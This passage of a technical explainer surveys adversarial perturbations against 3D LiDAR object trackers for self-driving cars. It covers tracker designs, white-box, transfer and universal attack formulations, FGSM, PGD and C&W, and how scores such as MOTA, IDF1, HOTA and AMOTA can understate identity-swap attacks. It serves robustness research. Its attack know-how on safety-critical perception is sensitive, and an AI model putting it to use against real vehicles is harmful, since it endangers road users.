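# Transferable and Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against 3D Multi-Object Tracking

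## How 3D trackers work and what an adversarial perturbation is

3D multi-object tracking means finding all the objects around a sensor in each frame, marking each with a box in three-dimensional space, and giving each object the same identity number over time. Self-driving cars rely on it because their planning software uses the past positions of every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian to predict where each will go. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a trained model's input that makes the model's output wrong. It is transferable if it also works on a model other than the one used to create it, and universal if it works unchanged on many different inputs.

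### From a LiDAR sweep to a set of tracks

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and times their reflections. One sweep produces a point cloud, an unordered set of 3D points. Frames in KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR, average about 120,000 points, but any given car may have very few of them. *P2B* (Qi, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 34% of KITTI's cars have fewer than 50 points.

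From these points, the tracker estimates a 3D box for each object, described by seven numbers: the centre $(x, y, z)$, the size $(w, l, h)$ and the yaw $\theta$, which is the heading angle around the vertical axis. The box has no roll or pitch because road users stay roughly level. It covers the entire object, including the sides that the laser never reached, so the tracker always has to infer part of the object's extent.

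Most multi-object trackers do this through "tracking by detection", in which one stage finds boxes in each frame separately and another links the boxes over time. A deliberately simple example is AB3DMOT, which Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019) built in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*. For each new frame, it does the following.

1. A pretrained detector takes the point cloud and returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score.
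2. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving state from noisy measurements, predicts where each existing track should be by now. It stores eleven numbers per track (the box, the score and three velocities) and assumes constant velocity, so the predicted $x$ is the old $x$ plus the distance covered in one frame.
3. Association matches new detections to existing tracks. The system compares every predicted box with every detected box, by overlap or by distance between centres, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching in the resulting table. The system then rejects any match that is too poor.
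4. Each matched track moves to a weighted average of its prediction and its detection. The less certain the prediction is relative to the detection, the more the detection counts.
5. Unmatched detections may start new tracks, and unmatched tracks may end.

The details of the last three steps affect what a corrupted detection can do. For cars on KITTI, Weng and colleagues got their best results with a rejection rule that accepted any match with an overlap of at least 0.01, where 1 would mean identical boxes. On nuScenes, which has a 32-beam LiDAR and a lower frame rate, they accepted centres up to 10 metres apart. This wide limit allows for movement between annotated frames, which come only twice a second. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that time. Raising the overlap threshold on KITTI to 0.25 increased the number of identity switches (a tracked object receiving a different identity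 number) from 0 to 19. But with a loose rule, a badly displaced detection can still be matched to the old track.

What happens then follows from the update step. In one dimension it reads

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(x_{\text{det}} - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pred}} + \sigma^2_{\text{det}}},$$

where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the uncertainties of the prediction and the detection. If the two are equal, a detection that is one metre off drags the track half a metre. It also shifts the velocity estimate, and so the error carries over into the next prediction.

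AB3DMOT creates a track only after a new detection has found matches in three further frames, and it keeps an unmatched track for two frames before deleting it. Both numbers are compromises. On KITTI cars, shortening the wait from three frames to one raised false positives from 365 to 797 and reduced misses from 788 to 693, while lengthening it to five reduced false positives to 278 and raised misses to 988. Other systems keep a running score for each track instead. In the Waymo Open Dataset's baseline tracker, which *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes, a track gains the detection's score whenever it finds a match and loses 0.3 whenever it does not, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. A track at the maximum therefore takes ten consecutive frames without a match to reach 0.

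The rest of the tracker depends on the detector. When Weng and colleagues replaced their LiDAR detector with a weaker one that uses a single camera image, false positives nearly tripled to 1,045 and misses more than doubled to 1,894, while identity switches went from 0 to 1. These errors occurred without an attack, but they suggest that poor detections mostly reduce a tracker's coverage, and that making it switch identities takes something more specific.

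This basic design has lasted. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) adds a turning rate to the Kalman state, which Weng and colleagues had tried and seen make almost no difference. The tracker in *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (April 2026) still predicts with a Kalman filter and associates by linear assignment, the kind of matching problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves.

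A second family of trackers learns to link boxes across frames instead of using hand-designed rules. *MUTR3D* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses "track queries", which are learned vectors that each stand for one possible object. In every frame, the network updates each query with image features from several cameras and reads one box from it. The tracker carries queries that found an object into the next frame, and boxes from the same query share an identity without a matching step. It also adds new queries in each frame to detect new objects, and still uses score thresholds to decide which queries to keep.

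### Trackers that follow one object

3D single-object tracking is a different task, in which the tracker receives the target's 3D box in the first frame and follows that object through the sequence. It needs no separate detector or association step because there is only one track. The box's size stays fixed after the first frame, so the tracker predicts only four numbers, the three centre coordinates and the yaw. To reduce computation, it searches only the area around the target's last known position. This makes errors dangerous, because a wrong box in one frame misplaces the next search area.

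Four designs come up again and again in the literature on attacks.

P2B, from Qi and colleagues, is a Siamese tracker, which uses the same network weights to process a template (the target's points) and the search area. It resamples the template to 512 points and the search area to 1,024, then reduces them to 64 and 128 "seeds" with learned features. P2B adds information from the template seeds to each search seed according to their similarity, then uses each search seed to predict the distance and direction to the target's centre. It clusters nearby predictions, called votes, generates a scored candidate box from each cluster, and selects the box with the highest score.

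Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Box-Aware Feature Enhancement for Single Object Tracking on Point Clouds*, noticed that P2B makes little use of the box it receives in the first frame. Two cars of different sizes can look the same when the laser reaches only a corner of each. Their tracker, BAT, measures each point's distances to the eight corners and centre of the box, and uses these nine distances to compare the template with the search area. It then votes exactly as P2B does.

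*3D Siamese Transformer Network for Single Object Tracking on Point Clouds* (Hui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced STNet, which also compares a template with a search area, but uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, to let each point draw on many others. STNet has no voting stage, and its final stage comes from V2B, an earlier tracker introduced in *3D Siamese Voxel-to-BEV Tracker for Sparse Point Clouds* (Hui, Wang and colleagues, 2021). That stage sorts the points into small cubes, flattens the cubes along the vertical axis into a bird's-eye-view map, and takes the map's highest response as the target's centre. Flattening helps because most of the cubes are empty, and a peak is easier to find on a dense 2D map.

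M2Track drops the template comparison. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond 3D Siamese Tracking* that LiDAR shapes are too bare and incomplete to match reliably when similar objects surround the target. M2Track merges two consecutive frames into one cloud, marks each point with its time, and separates the target's points from the rest. It then predicts the target's relative motion $(\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta z, \Delta\theta)$ between the frames and applies it to the previous box. A second stage overlays the two partial views to get a denser shape and refines the box. *SiamMo* (2024) combines elements of matching and motion-based tracking by extracting features from both frames with a Siamese network and predicting motion from them.

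### Perturbing a point cloud

Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers. The best-known explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which considers a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If each input changes by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. With many inputs, this increase can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, since its expected effect on the sum is zero. Neural networks are linear enough to be vulnerable in the same way. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of 0.25 per pixel raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

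The argument carries over to point clouds less neatly than one might expect. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while a car with 50 LiDAR points offers 150 coordinates, so there are fewer small changes to add up (although an attacker may alter the background points as well). A point cloud also has no grid and no fixed order, and the number of points on a target changes from one frame to the next. On the other hand, an attacker can do things to a point cloud that have no counterpart in an image. There are three basic operations:

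- moving points, which replaces the cloud $\mathbf{P}$ by $\mathbf{P} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ holds one 3D displacement per point;
- adding points, which replaces $\mathbf{P}$ by $\mathbf{P} \cup \mathbf{A}$ for some small set $\mathbf{A}$;
- removing points, which replaces $\mathbf{P}$ by $\mathbf{P} \setminus \mathbf{R}$, where $\mathbf{R}$ is a subset of $\mathbf{P}$.

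A perturbation only counts as adversarial if it is small, and each operation needs its own definition of "small". For moved points, the simplest is the max norm, under which no coordinate may change by more than $\epsilon$. Another is an average gap between the original and the altered cloud, such as the Chamfer distance. For added or removed points, the natural limit is on their number, perhaps with a rule about how far an added point may lie from the real surface. None of these limits guarantees that a real sensor could produce the result. For example, a point that moves five centimetres sideways no longer sits on the laser beam that recorded it. This kind of attack is digital, meaning that it edits the recorded data, and it measures how sensitive the tracker's software is to those edits.

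### One frame, another tracker, many inputs

Tian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR Point Cloud Tracking Against Adversarial Attack*, wrote the attack on a single-object tracker as an optimisation problem, and their notation stretches to cover the other cases. Let $\mathbf{P}_t$ be the point cloud at frame $t$, $\mathbf{B}_t^*$ the target's true box, and $f$ the victim tracker, the one whose performance under attack is measured. ($f$ also takes the first frame and its box, left out here for brevity.) Let $\mathcal{D}$ measure the difference between two clouds, and let IoU be the overlap of two boxes, their shared volume divided by the volume they cover together. The attacker looks for the smallest change that pushes the overlap below some threshold $\eta$:

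$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}_t}\ \mathcal{D}(\mathbf{P}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta}_t,\, \mathbf{P}_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{IoU}\big(f(\mathbf{P}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta}_t),\, \mathbf{B}_t^*\big) < \eta .$$

In a white-box attack, the attacker solves this problem with full access to the architecture and weights of $f$. In practice, the attacker follows the gradient of $f$ with respect to its input, starting over for each frame.

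An attacker without that access can use a surrogate tracker $g$, whose internals are known:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_t^{g} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}_t}\ \mathcal{D}(\mathbf{P}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta}_t,\, \mathbf{P}_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{IoU}\big(g(\mathbf{P}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta}_t),\, \mathbf{B}_t^*\big) < \eta .$$

The attacker then feeds $\mathbf{P}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta}_t^{g}$ to $f$ and checks whether the overlap of $f$'s box with the true one also falls below $\eta$. This isn't guaranteed, because the problem the attacker solved doesn't involve $f$. Solving it better may even make transfer less likely, since the smallest perturbation that defeats $g$ is only just large enough to make $g$ fail, and $f$ fails at a slightly different point. Tian and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why perturbations transfer poorly. It implies a trade-off between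 small size and good transfer, so a result on one is hard to judge without the other.

Black-box attacks are either transfer attacks or query attacks. A query attack sends inputs to the victim model and uses only its outputs, for example to estimate the gradient from many slightly different inputs. Tian and colleagues chose a transfer attack for LiDAR trackers because it works more easily on complicated architectures. Query attacks have mostly targeted image classifiers.

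A universal perturbation $\mathbf{v}$ has to work on most inputs without any recomputation:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{v} \text{ with } \|\mathbf{v}\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{such that} \quad \Pr_{\mathbf{P} \sim \mathcal{S}}\Big[\mathrm{IoU}\big(f(\mathbf{P} \oplus \mathbf{v}),\, \mathbf{B}^*\big) < \eta\Big] \ge 1 - \rho .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of frames and targets the attacker cares about, $\mathbf{B}^*$ is the true box for $\mathbf{P}$, and $\rho$ is the share of inputs on which the perturbation may fail. The symbol $\oplus$ means "apply to", since ordinary addition doesn't work on clouds with different numbers of unordered points. In a point cloud, $\mathbf{v}$ might be a few extra points at fixed positions relative to the target, or a rule that moves points according to where they lie in the box. In either case, $\|\mathbf{v}\|$ stands for whatever size limit applies.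 The attacker should compute $\mathbf{v}$ on some scenes and test it on others; otherwise a high success rate may only show that $\mathbf{v}$ fits the scenes it came from. If the attacker computes $\mathbf{v}$ using $g$ instead of $f$ and then tests it on $f$, it must be both universal and transferable to succeed.

### FGSM, PGD and C&W

Box overlap is hard to optimise directly because its gradient is difficult to compute for two cuboids and is zero when they don't touch. Attackers therefore choose a smooth loss $\mathcal{L}$ that grows as the tracker's output gets worse. The formula for this loss depends on the tracker design, and attackers maximise it with one of three standard methods from image classification.

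The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{P}}\, \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{P})\big).$$

Every coordinate moves by $\epsilon$, the maximum allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best possible step if the loss is linear and a rough approximation otherwise. It requires one gradient computation.

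Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the limit:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\boldsymbol{\delta}_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{P}}\, \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{P} + \boldsymbol{\delta}_k)\big)\Big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually finds much stronger perturbations than FGSM because it can follow the curvature of the loss. The method is associated with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which is mainly about defence and trains networks on the worst perturbations the attack can find.

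C&W takes its name from Carlini and Wagner and comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It has no fixed allowance. In outline, it minimises

$$\mathcal{D}(\mathbf{P} + \boldsymbol{\delta},\, \mathbf{P}) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{P} + \boldsymbol{\delta})$$

with an ordinary optimiser, where $\lambda$ sets how much damage is worth how much distortion. FGSM and PGD look for the most harm within a given size, whereas C&W looks for a small change that does enough harm. A table that ranks the three by damage alone will therefore tend to make C&W look weak.

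### Transfer to what?

The word "transfer" covers at least three different experiments, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Transfer across trackers means applying the same perturbed input to a different model, as in the second problem above. Work on image classifiers gave good reason to expect some transfer, because the same adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures or networks trained on different subsets of the data. Transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other, so the choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of method. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network normally and another on adversarial examples. Perturbations made with the normal network gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%, while perturbations made with the adversarially trained network gave the normal one an error rate of 40.9%.

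Transfer across scenes keeps the model and changes the input. This is universality.

Transferring an attack to another dataset changes the sensor, the streets and usually the trained weights all at once. A low score under attack on the new dataset means little unless one knows the tracker's score there without the attack, which may already be low. Hui and colleagues ran a KITTI-trained STNet on nuScenes without an attack, and its mean Success, a score based on box overlap, was 26.9, compared with 61.3 on KITTI. P2B's fell from 42.4 to 22.9. Part of the drop arises because nuScenes is harder. When Tian and colleagues retrained STNet on nuScenes, it scored only 40.6 on cars, compared with 32.2 for the KITTI-trained version and 72.1 for cars on KITTI. They report results on both datasets, but they retrained every victim on each, so they did not directly test whether a perturbation transfers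 from one dataset to the other.

### What multi-object tracking adds

Most published work on transferable attacks against 3D trackers tests single-object LiDAR trackers. All four trackers that Tian and colleagues attack are of this kind, so their results are not about multi-object tracking.

An attack on a multi-object tracker needs a different condition for success. A single-object tracker fails when its one box drifts off the target. A multi-object tracker returns a set of boxes with identity numbers, and it can fail by missing an object, inventing one, or swapping two identities even when every box is perfect. The overlap condition in the three problems above does not detect such a swap. A perturbation near one car may also improve or worsen the tracking of its neighbours.

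Association gets in the way of the attacker's usual tools. In a tracker like AB3DMOT, the Hungarian algorithm's output is a discrete choice: small changes to the boxes leave the matching exactly as it was, until at some point it flips. A gradient computed through the detector says how to move a box, but it gives no hint of how far the box must move to win a different match. (Trackers with learned queries have no such step between detection and identity, so they may be easier to attack by gradient.)

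Track management can also limit the effect of detection errors. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied multi-object tracking in ordinary camera images, with 2D boxes. Under common settings for a 30-frames-per-second system, the tracker keeps a track for 60 frames without a detection. An attack that only hides an object from the detector must therefore succeed in 60 consecutive frames to erase the track, which they estimate takes a success rate of at least 98% per frame. This protection depends on the settings, and AB3DMOT's provide far less of it. AB3DMOT keeps a track through only two frames without a detection, about 0.2 seconds on KITTI, and an object that reappears after that has to qualify for a new track and gets a new identity number.

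## How tracking losses are measured on KITTI and nuScenes

Researchers mostly test attacks on 3D trackers using two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They run a tracker on recorded drives with and without the perturbation, compare its boxes with human-drawn ones, and report how far a score falls. The apparent damage depends heavily on which score they use. Some scores barely change when a tracker mistakes one car for another, and two different formulas share the name AMOTA.

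### The two datasets

KITTI's tracking benchmark has 21 training sequences and 29 test sequences. The organisers do not release the true boxes for the test sequences, so attack studies use the training sequences, in which Tian and colleagues count only 808 objects to track. Studies that set some of these sequences aside for training have even fewer objects left for evaluation. Weng and colleagues, for instance, evaluated AB3DMOT on 11 of the 21.

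KITTI's official leaderboard is of limited use for 3D tracking. According to its page, *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*, it covers only cars and pedestrians and scores 2D boxes in the camera image. Weng and colleagues objected that a tracker can get an object's distance wrong and still score well if its box lands in the right part of the image, so they wrote a replacement tool that compares the boxes in 3D. An attack that pushes boxes away from the camera along the line of sight could therefore cause serious 3D tracking errors but barely lower the leaderboard score.

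nuScenes is much larger. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with 1.4 million 3D boxes against KITTI's 200,000. They picked the scenes by hand for dense traffic, rare objects and risky situations such as jaywalking. About a fifth of the labelled frames show rain and about an eighth show night driving. The standard split gives 700 scenes to training, 150 to validation and 150 to testing, and the tracking task covers seven classes. Annotators labelled every object with at least one LiDAR or radar point on it, so some targets offer an attacker almost nothing to perturb.

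The nuScenes LiDAR spins 20 times a second, but annotators labelled only two frames a second. The rules allow detectors to use the last half second of data, which is ten sweeps. One of Caesar and colleagues' baseline detectors scored 28.8 in mean average precision (mAP, the usual detection score) with ten sweeps and 21.9 with one. An attack that alters only the newest sweep changes about a tenth of the input to a ten-sweep detector, so a study on nuScenes needs to report which sweeps it perturbed.

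The two datasets also have different criteria for a correct box. KITTI evaluations require a minimum overlap with the true box, and the choice of minimum affects the score. AB3DMOT's accuracy on KITTI cars was 86.2% when Weng and colleagues required an overlap of 0.25, 84.0% at 0.5 and 57.1% at 0.7. In nuScenes, a box is correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the true centre on the ground plane, regardless of its size and heading. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule because a small error can reduce the overlap to zero for thin objects such as pedestrians and bicycles.

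If a perturbation slides the box of a 1.8-metre-wide car one metre sideways, its overlap with the true box falls to about 0.29. This is below KITTI's threshold of 0.5, so the result counts as one missed car and one false positive. On nuScenes, where boxes are matched by the distance between their centres, the box still counts as correct, even if the attack also turns it by 90 degrees. Some of the difference between results on the two datasets may therefore come from the matching rules rather than the tracker.

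### Success and Precision

Single-object trackers have their own two scores, Success and Precision. Success is the share of frames in which the overlap between the predicted and true boxes exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of frames in which the distance between the two boxes' centres is below a threshold, averaged over thresholds that conventionally run from 0 to 2 metres.

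$$\text{Success} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[o_t > u]\, du = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t o_t$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^2 \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[e_t < d]\, dd = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{e_t}{2}\right)$$

The right-hand sides are easier to interpret. Success is the average overlap, which papers multiply by 100. In practice, the equality is approximate because software uses a finite set of thresholds. A box one metre off gets half the maximum Precision score, and a box more than two metres off gets zero.

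Both scores combine how far the box drifts with how early the tracker fails. For example, a tracker might keep an overlap of 0.8 until it loses the car for good. In a 100-frame sequence, its Success is 64 if it loses the car after frame 80 and 16 if it loses it after frame 20. An attack that works on the first few frames will therefore look much stronger than one that causes the same failure only near the end.

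### MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA

Success and Precision compare one predicted box with one true box per frame, so they cannot measure multi-object tracking. The oldest score still in wide use for this task is MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy). As Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) explain in *HOTA*, the evaluator matches predicted to true boxes one-to-one in each frame and counts three kinds of error:

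$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{IDS}}{\mathrm{GT}}$$

FN is the number of true boxes the tracker missed, FP the number of false boxes, IDS the number of identity switches and GT the number of true boxes. A perfect tracker scores 1. The score has no lower limit, because a tracker can produce any number of false boxes.

MOTA counts an identity switch as one error, in the frame where the identity number changes. It compares each match only with the previous match of the same object, so if the tracker keeps the wrong number from then on, MOTA counts no further errors for that switch.

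IDF1 works on whole tracks. The evaluator pairs each predicted track with at most one true track, choosing the pairs that leave the fewest boxes unexplained over the full sequence. IDTP counts the boxes that agree within those pairs, and IDFP and IDFN count the remaining predicted and true boxes:

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IDTP}}{2\,\mathrm{IDTP} + \mathrm{IDFP} + \mathrm{IDFN}}$$

*MOTChallenge* (2020), which describes a benchmark for tracking in ordinary video, defines IDF1 as the number of correctly identified boxes divided by the average of the true and predicted box counts. Luiten and colleagues point out that better detection does not always raise IDF1.

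Their alternative, HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), multiplies a detection score by an association score. For each correctly matched box $c$, TPA is the number of matches with the same predicted identity and the same true identity as $c$. FNA is the number of other true boxes of that object, and FPA the number of other predicted boxes in that track. Then

$$\mathcal{A}(c) = \frac{\mathrm{TPA}}{\mathrm{TPA} + \mathrm{FNA} + \mathrm{FPA}}, \qquad \text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{TP}}{\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FN}+\mathrm{FP}} \cdot \frac{1}{\mathrm{TP}}\sum_{c} \mathcal{A}(c)}$$

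where TP is the number of matched boxes and $\alpha$ is the overlap that a match requires. The final score is the average over 19 values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.95, so loosely fitting boxes lower it too. KITTI has ranked trackers by HOTA since February 2021. In mid-2026 the leading entry for cars had 83.2%, and AB3DMOT had 70.0%.

### Two cars, two attacks

An example shows how far these scores can disagree. Two cars drive through a scene, each with 50 true boxes. Without an attack, the tracker misses five boxes on each car, adds five false boxes under other identity numbers and never switches a car's identity number. One attack makes the tracker miss ten more boxes on each car. A second attack hides no boxes but makes the tracker swap the two cars' identity numbers halfway through the scene and keep them swapped until the end. Assume that every correct box matches its true box exactly.

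| | Misses | False boxes | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 20 more boxes hidden | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Identities swapped halfway | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The swap adds one identity switch per car, so MOTA falls from $1 - 15/100$ to $1 - 17/100$. Each predicted track follows one car for half the scene and the other car for the rest. Whichever way the evaluator pairs the tracks, only 45 of the 90 correctly placed boxes carry the right identity, so IDF1 falls from $180/195$ to $90/195$.

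The same swap affects MOTA even less in longer scenes. With 500 true boxes per car, it would lower MOTA by 0.002 but still halve IDF1.

Both attacks lower HOTA, but they affect its components differently. Association precision, the average share of a predicted track that stays on one object, remains at 1.0 when the attack hides boxes and drops to about 0.5 after the swap.

Luiten and colleagues suggest that a driver-assistance system mainly needs to detect every pedestrian and can tolerate some association errors, such as identity swaps. But they also note that predicting short-term motion, which is what a planner uses tracks for, requires tracks that do not mix several objects. Reporting only MOTA could easily hide most of the damage done by an attack on association.

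### AMOTA

MOTA has another drawback, which is that it depends on a confidence threshold. Every track has a confidence score, and someone has to decide how confident the tracker must be before a track counts. With a low threshold there are many false boxes, and with a high one there are many misses. Weng and colleagues proposed averaging MOTA over many thresholds, and they defined those thresholds by recall, the share of true objects that the tracker finds. Their original AMOTA is

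$$\text{AMOTA} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r} \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{FP}_r + \mathrm{FN}_r + \mathrm{IDS}_r}{\mathrm{GT}}\right)$$

with $L = 40$ recall levels $r$ from 2.5% to 100%. A tracker operating at recall $r$ misses at least a share $1-r$ of the objects by definition, so its MOTA can be at most $r$. The average can therefore reach only about 50%, even for a perfect tracker. To fix this, they subtracted the unavoidable misses and rescaled:

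$$\text{sMOTA}_r = \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\mathrm{IDS}_r + \mathrm{FP}_r + \mathrm{FN}_r - (1-r)\,\mathrm{GT}}{r\,\mathrm{GT}}\right)$$

Caesar and colleagues adopted this scaled version, averaged over 40 recall levels from 10% to 100%, as the main nuScenes tracking score. Both papers call the average sAMOTA, but most papers that use the benchmark call it AMOTA, including *CFTrack* (2021), which tracks with radar and cameras, and *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving*.

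Scaled and unscaled AMOTA give very different numbers. On KITTI cars, AB3DMOT has an unscaled AMOTA of 45.4% and a scaled one of 93.3%. Papers do not always specify which version they report. Zhang and colleagues print the unscaled formula beside a list of nuScenes results, but one score in the list, 0.687, is above that formula's maximum and must come from the scaled version. *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset recorded with roadside sensors, also defines AMOTA without scaling.

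Only the scaled version cannot fall below zero. *NOVA* (2026), which tracks object types absent from its training data, reports AMOTAs of −141.78 and −129.85 on such objects in one dataset, which would be impossible under the scaled formula. This limit is a drawback for attack studies because once sMOTA reaches zero at some recall level, a stronger attack cannot lower it further.

Without an attack, current trackers score about 75% on nuScenes. *Easy-Poly* (2025) reports 76.3% on the test set and 75.6% on the validation set for a tracking-by-detection system. *FutrTrack* (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) reports 74.7% on the test set for a tracker with learned queries that combines cameras and LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 list gives 66.5% and 68.7% for two LiDAR trackers, and 20.1% and 24.2% for two camera trackers.

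These figures are a poor guide to the clean score an attack study should expect from its own setup. Three groups have run AB3DMOT without any attack on the nuScenes validation set, using boxes from the same detection method, Megvii. Caesar and colleagues got 17.9%, Weng and colleagues got 39.9% with their own temporary evaluation tool, and *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* lists 50.9% for its reimplementation. Differences in implementation and evaluation produced this 33-point gap, which is larger than the loss many attacks cause, so an attack's loss has to be measured against a clean run of the same code.

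Like MOTA, AMOTA gives little weight to identity errors. In the two-car example, the swap lowers the tracker's sMOTA at 90% recall only from 0.94 to 0.92. Under the hiding attack, the tracker still has an sMOTA of 0.93 at 70% recall, but it can no longer reach any higher recall level. AMOTA falls because each unreached level counts as zero.

Averaging over recall levels also hides damage to the confidence scores. If an attack halves every score, the tracks keep their order, so each recall level selects the same tracks as before. AMOTA does not change, even though a car with a fixed confidence threshold could lose half its tracks. Plain MOTA on nuScenes has a similar problem, because the official software tries every recall threshold and reports results at the one with the highest sMOTA. This effectively retunes the tracker after the attack, which would not be possible on the road.

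nuScenes has two less familiar scores that suit attack studies well. Track initialisation duration is the time until the tracker first finds an object, and longest gap duration is the longest time for which it then loses the object. For an object that the tracker never finds, both equal the full length of the true track. Caesar and colleagues introduced them because several short gaps may be more acceptable than one gap of several seconds. Two attacks that hide the same number of boxes get the same FN, but the one that hides them consecutively is probably more dangerous.

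### Drop rates

To compare attacks across trackers, studies usually divide the loss by the clean score. If $S$ is the clean score and $\tilde{S}$ the score under attack,

$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{S - \tilde{S}}{S}.$$

Tian and colleagues call the drop rate the "attack success rate" when $S$ is Success. This name can mislead because the phrase normally means the share of attempts that succeed, and a drop rate of 40% does not mean that 40% of attempts succeeded.

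In the two-car example, hiding boxes gives a drop rate of 24% in MOTA and 13% in IDF1, while the swap gives 2% in MOTA and 50% in IDF1. The swap therefore looks like the worse attack under IDF1 but not under MOTA.

### How visible the change is

A study also has to report the size of the perturbation, and the usual measures are the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. Both start from the distance between each point in one cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other. With $\mathbf{P}$ as the original cloud and $\tilde{\mathbf{P}}$ as the altered one, Tian and colleagues define them as

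$$\mathrm{CD} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{P}|}\sum_{\mathbf{p}\in\mathbf{P}} \min_{\tilde{\mathbf{p}}\in\tilde{\mathbf{P}}} \|\mathbf{p}-\tilde{\mathbf{p}}\|_2 + \frac{1}{|\tilde{\mathbf{P}}|}\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{p}}\in\tilde{\mathbf{P}}} \min_{\mathbf{p}\in\mathbf{P}} \|\mathbf{p}-\tilde{\mathbf{p}}\|_2$$

$$\mathrm{HD} = \max\left\{\max_{\mathbf{p}\in\mathbf{P}} \min_{\tilde{\mathbf{p}}\in\tilde{\mathbf{P}}} \|\mathbf{p}-\tilde{\mathbf{p}}\|_2,\ \max_{\tilde{\mathbf{p}}\in\tilde{\mathbf{P}}} \min_{\mathbf{p}\in\mathbf{P}} \|\mathbf{p}-\tilde{\mathbf{p}}\|_2\right\}$$

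The Chamfer distance is an average and the Hausdorff distance is a maximum, so they can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. On a car with 50 well-spaced points, moving every point by 5 centimetres gives a Chamfer distance of 0.10 metres and a Hausdorff distance of 0.05 metres. Moving a single point one metre into empty space gives a Chamfer distance between 0.02 and 0.04 metres and a Hausdorff distance of 1 metre.

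Chamfer distances from different papers are rarely comparable. The value depends on whether the average runs over the target's 50 points or all 120,000 points in a KITTI frame, and some implementations square the distances or sum them without dividing. Under the formulas above, the Chamfer distance can never exceed twice the Hausdorff distance, yet Tian and colleagues report, for example, a Chamfer distance of 5.18 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.09 for the same perturbation. Their Chamfer figures must therefore be on another scale, possibly because they sum over paired points, as one passage in their paper describes. The figures can still be used to compare attacks within the paper.

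The Chamfer distance is also a poor way to compare attacks that use different operations. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the LiDAR detector SECOND using simulated driving data. Moving points by up to 10 centimetres gave a Chamfer distance of 0.015, while deleting 1.5% of the points gave 0.200, about 13 times as much. The deletion did less harm, leaving the detector with 85% of its clean mAP, compared with 73% when points were moved. Its Chamfer distance was probably high because some deleted points were isolated, with their nearest neighbours far away, rather than because the deletion was 13 times easier to notice.

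### What a fair transfer test needs

A poor choice of score is only one way a test of transfer from a surrogate to another tracker can go wrong.

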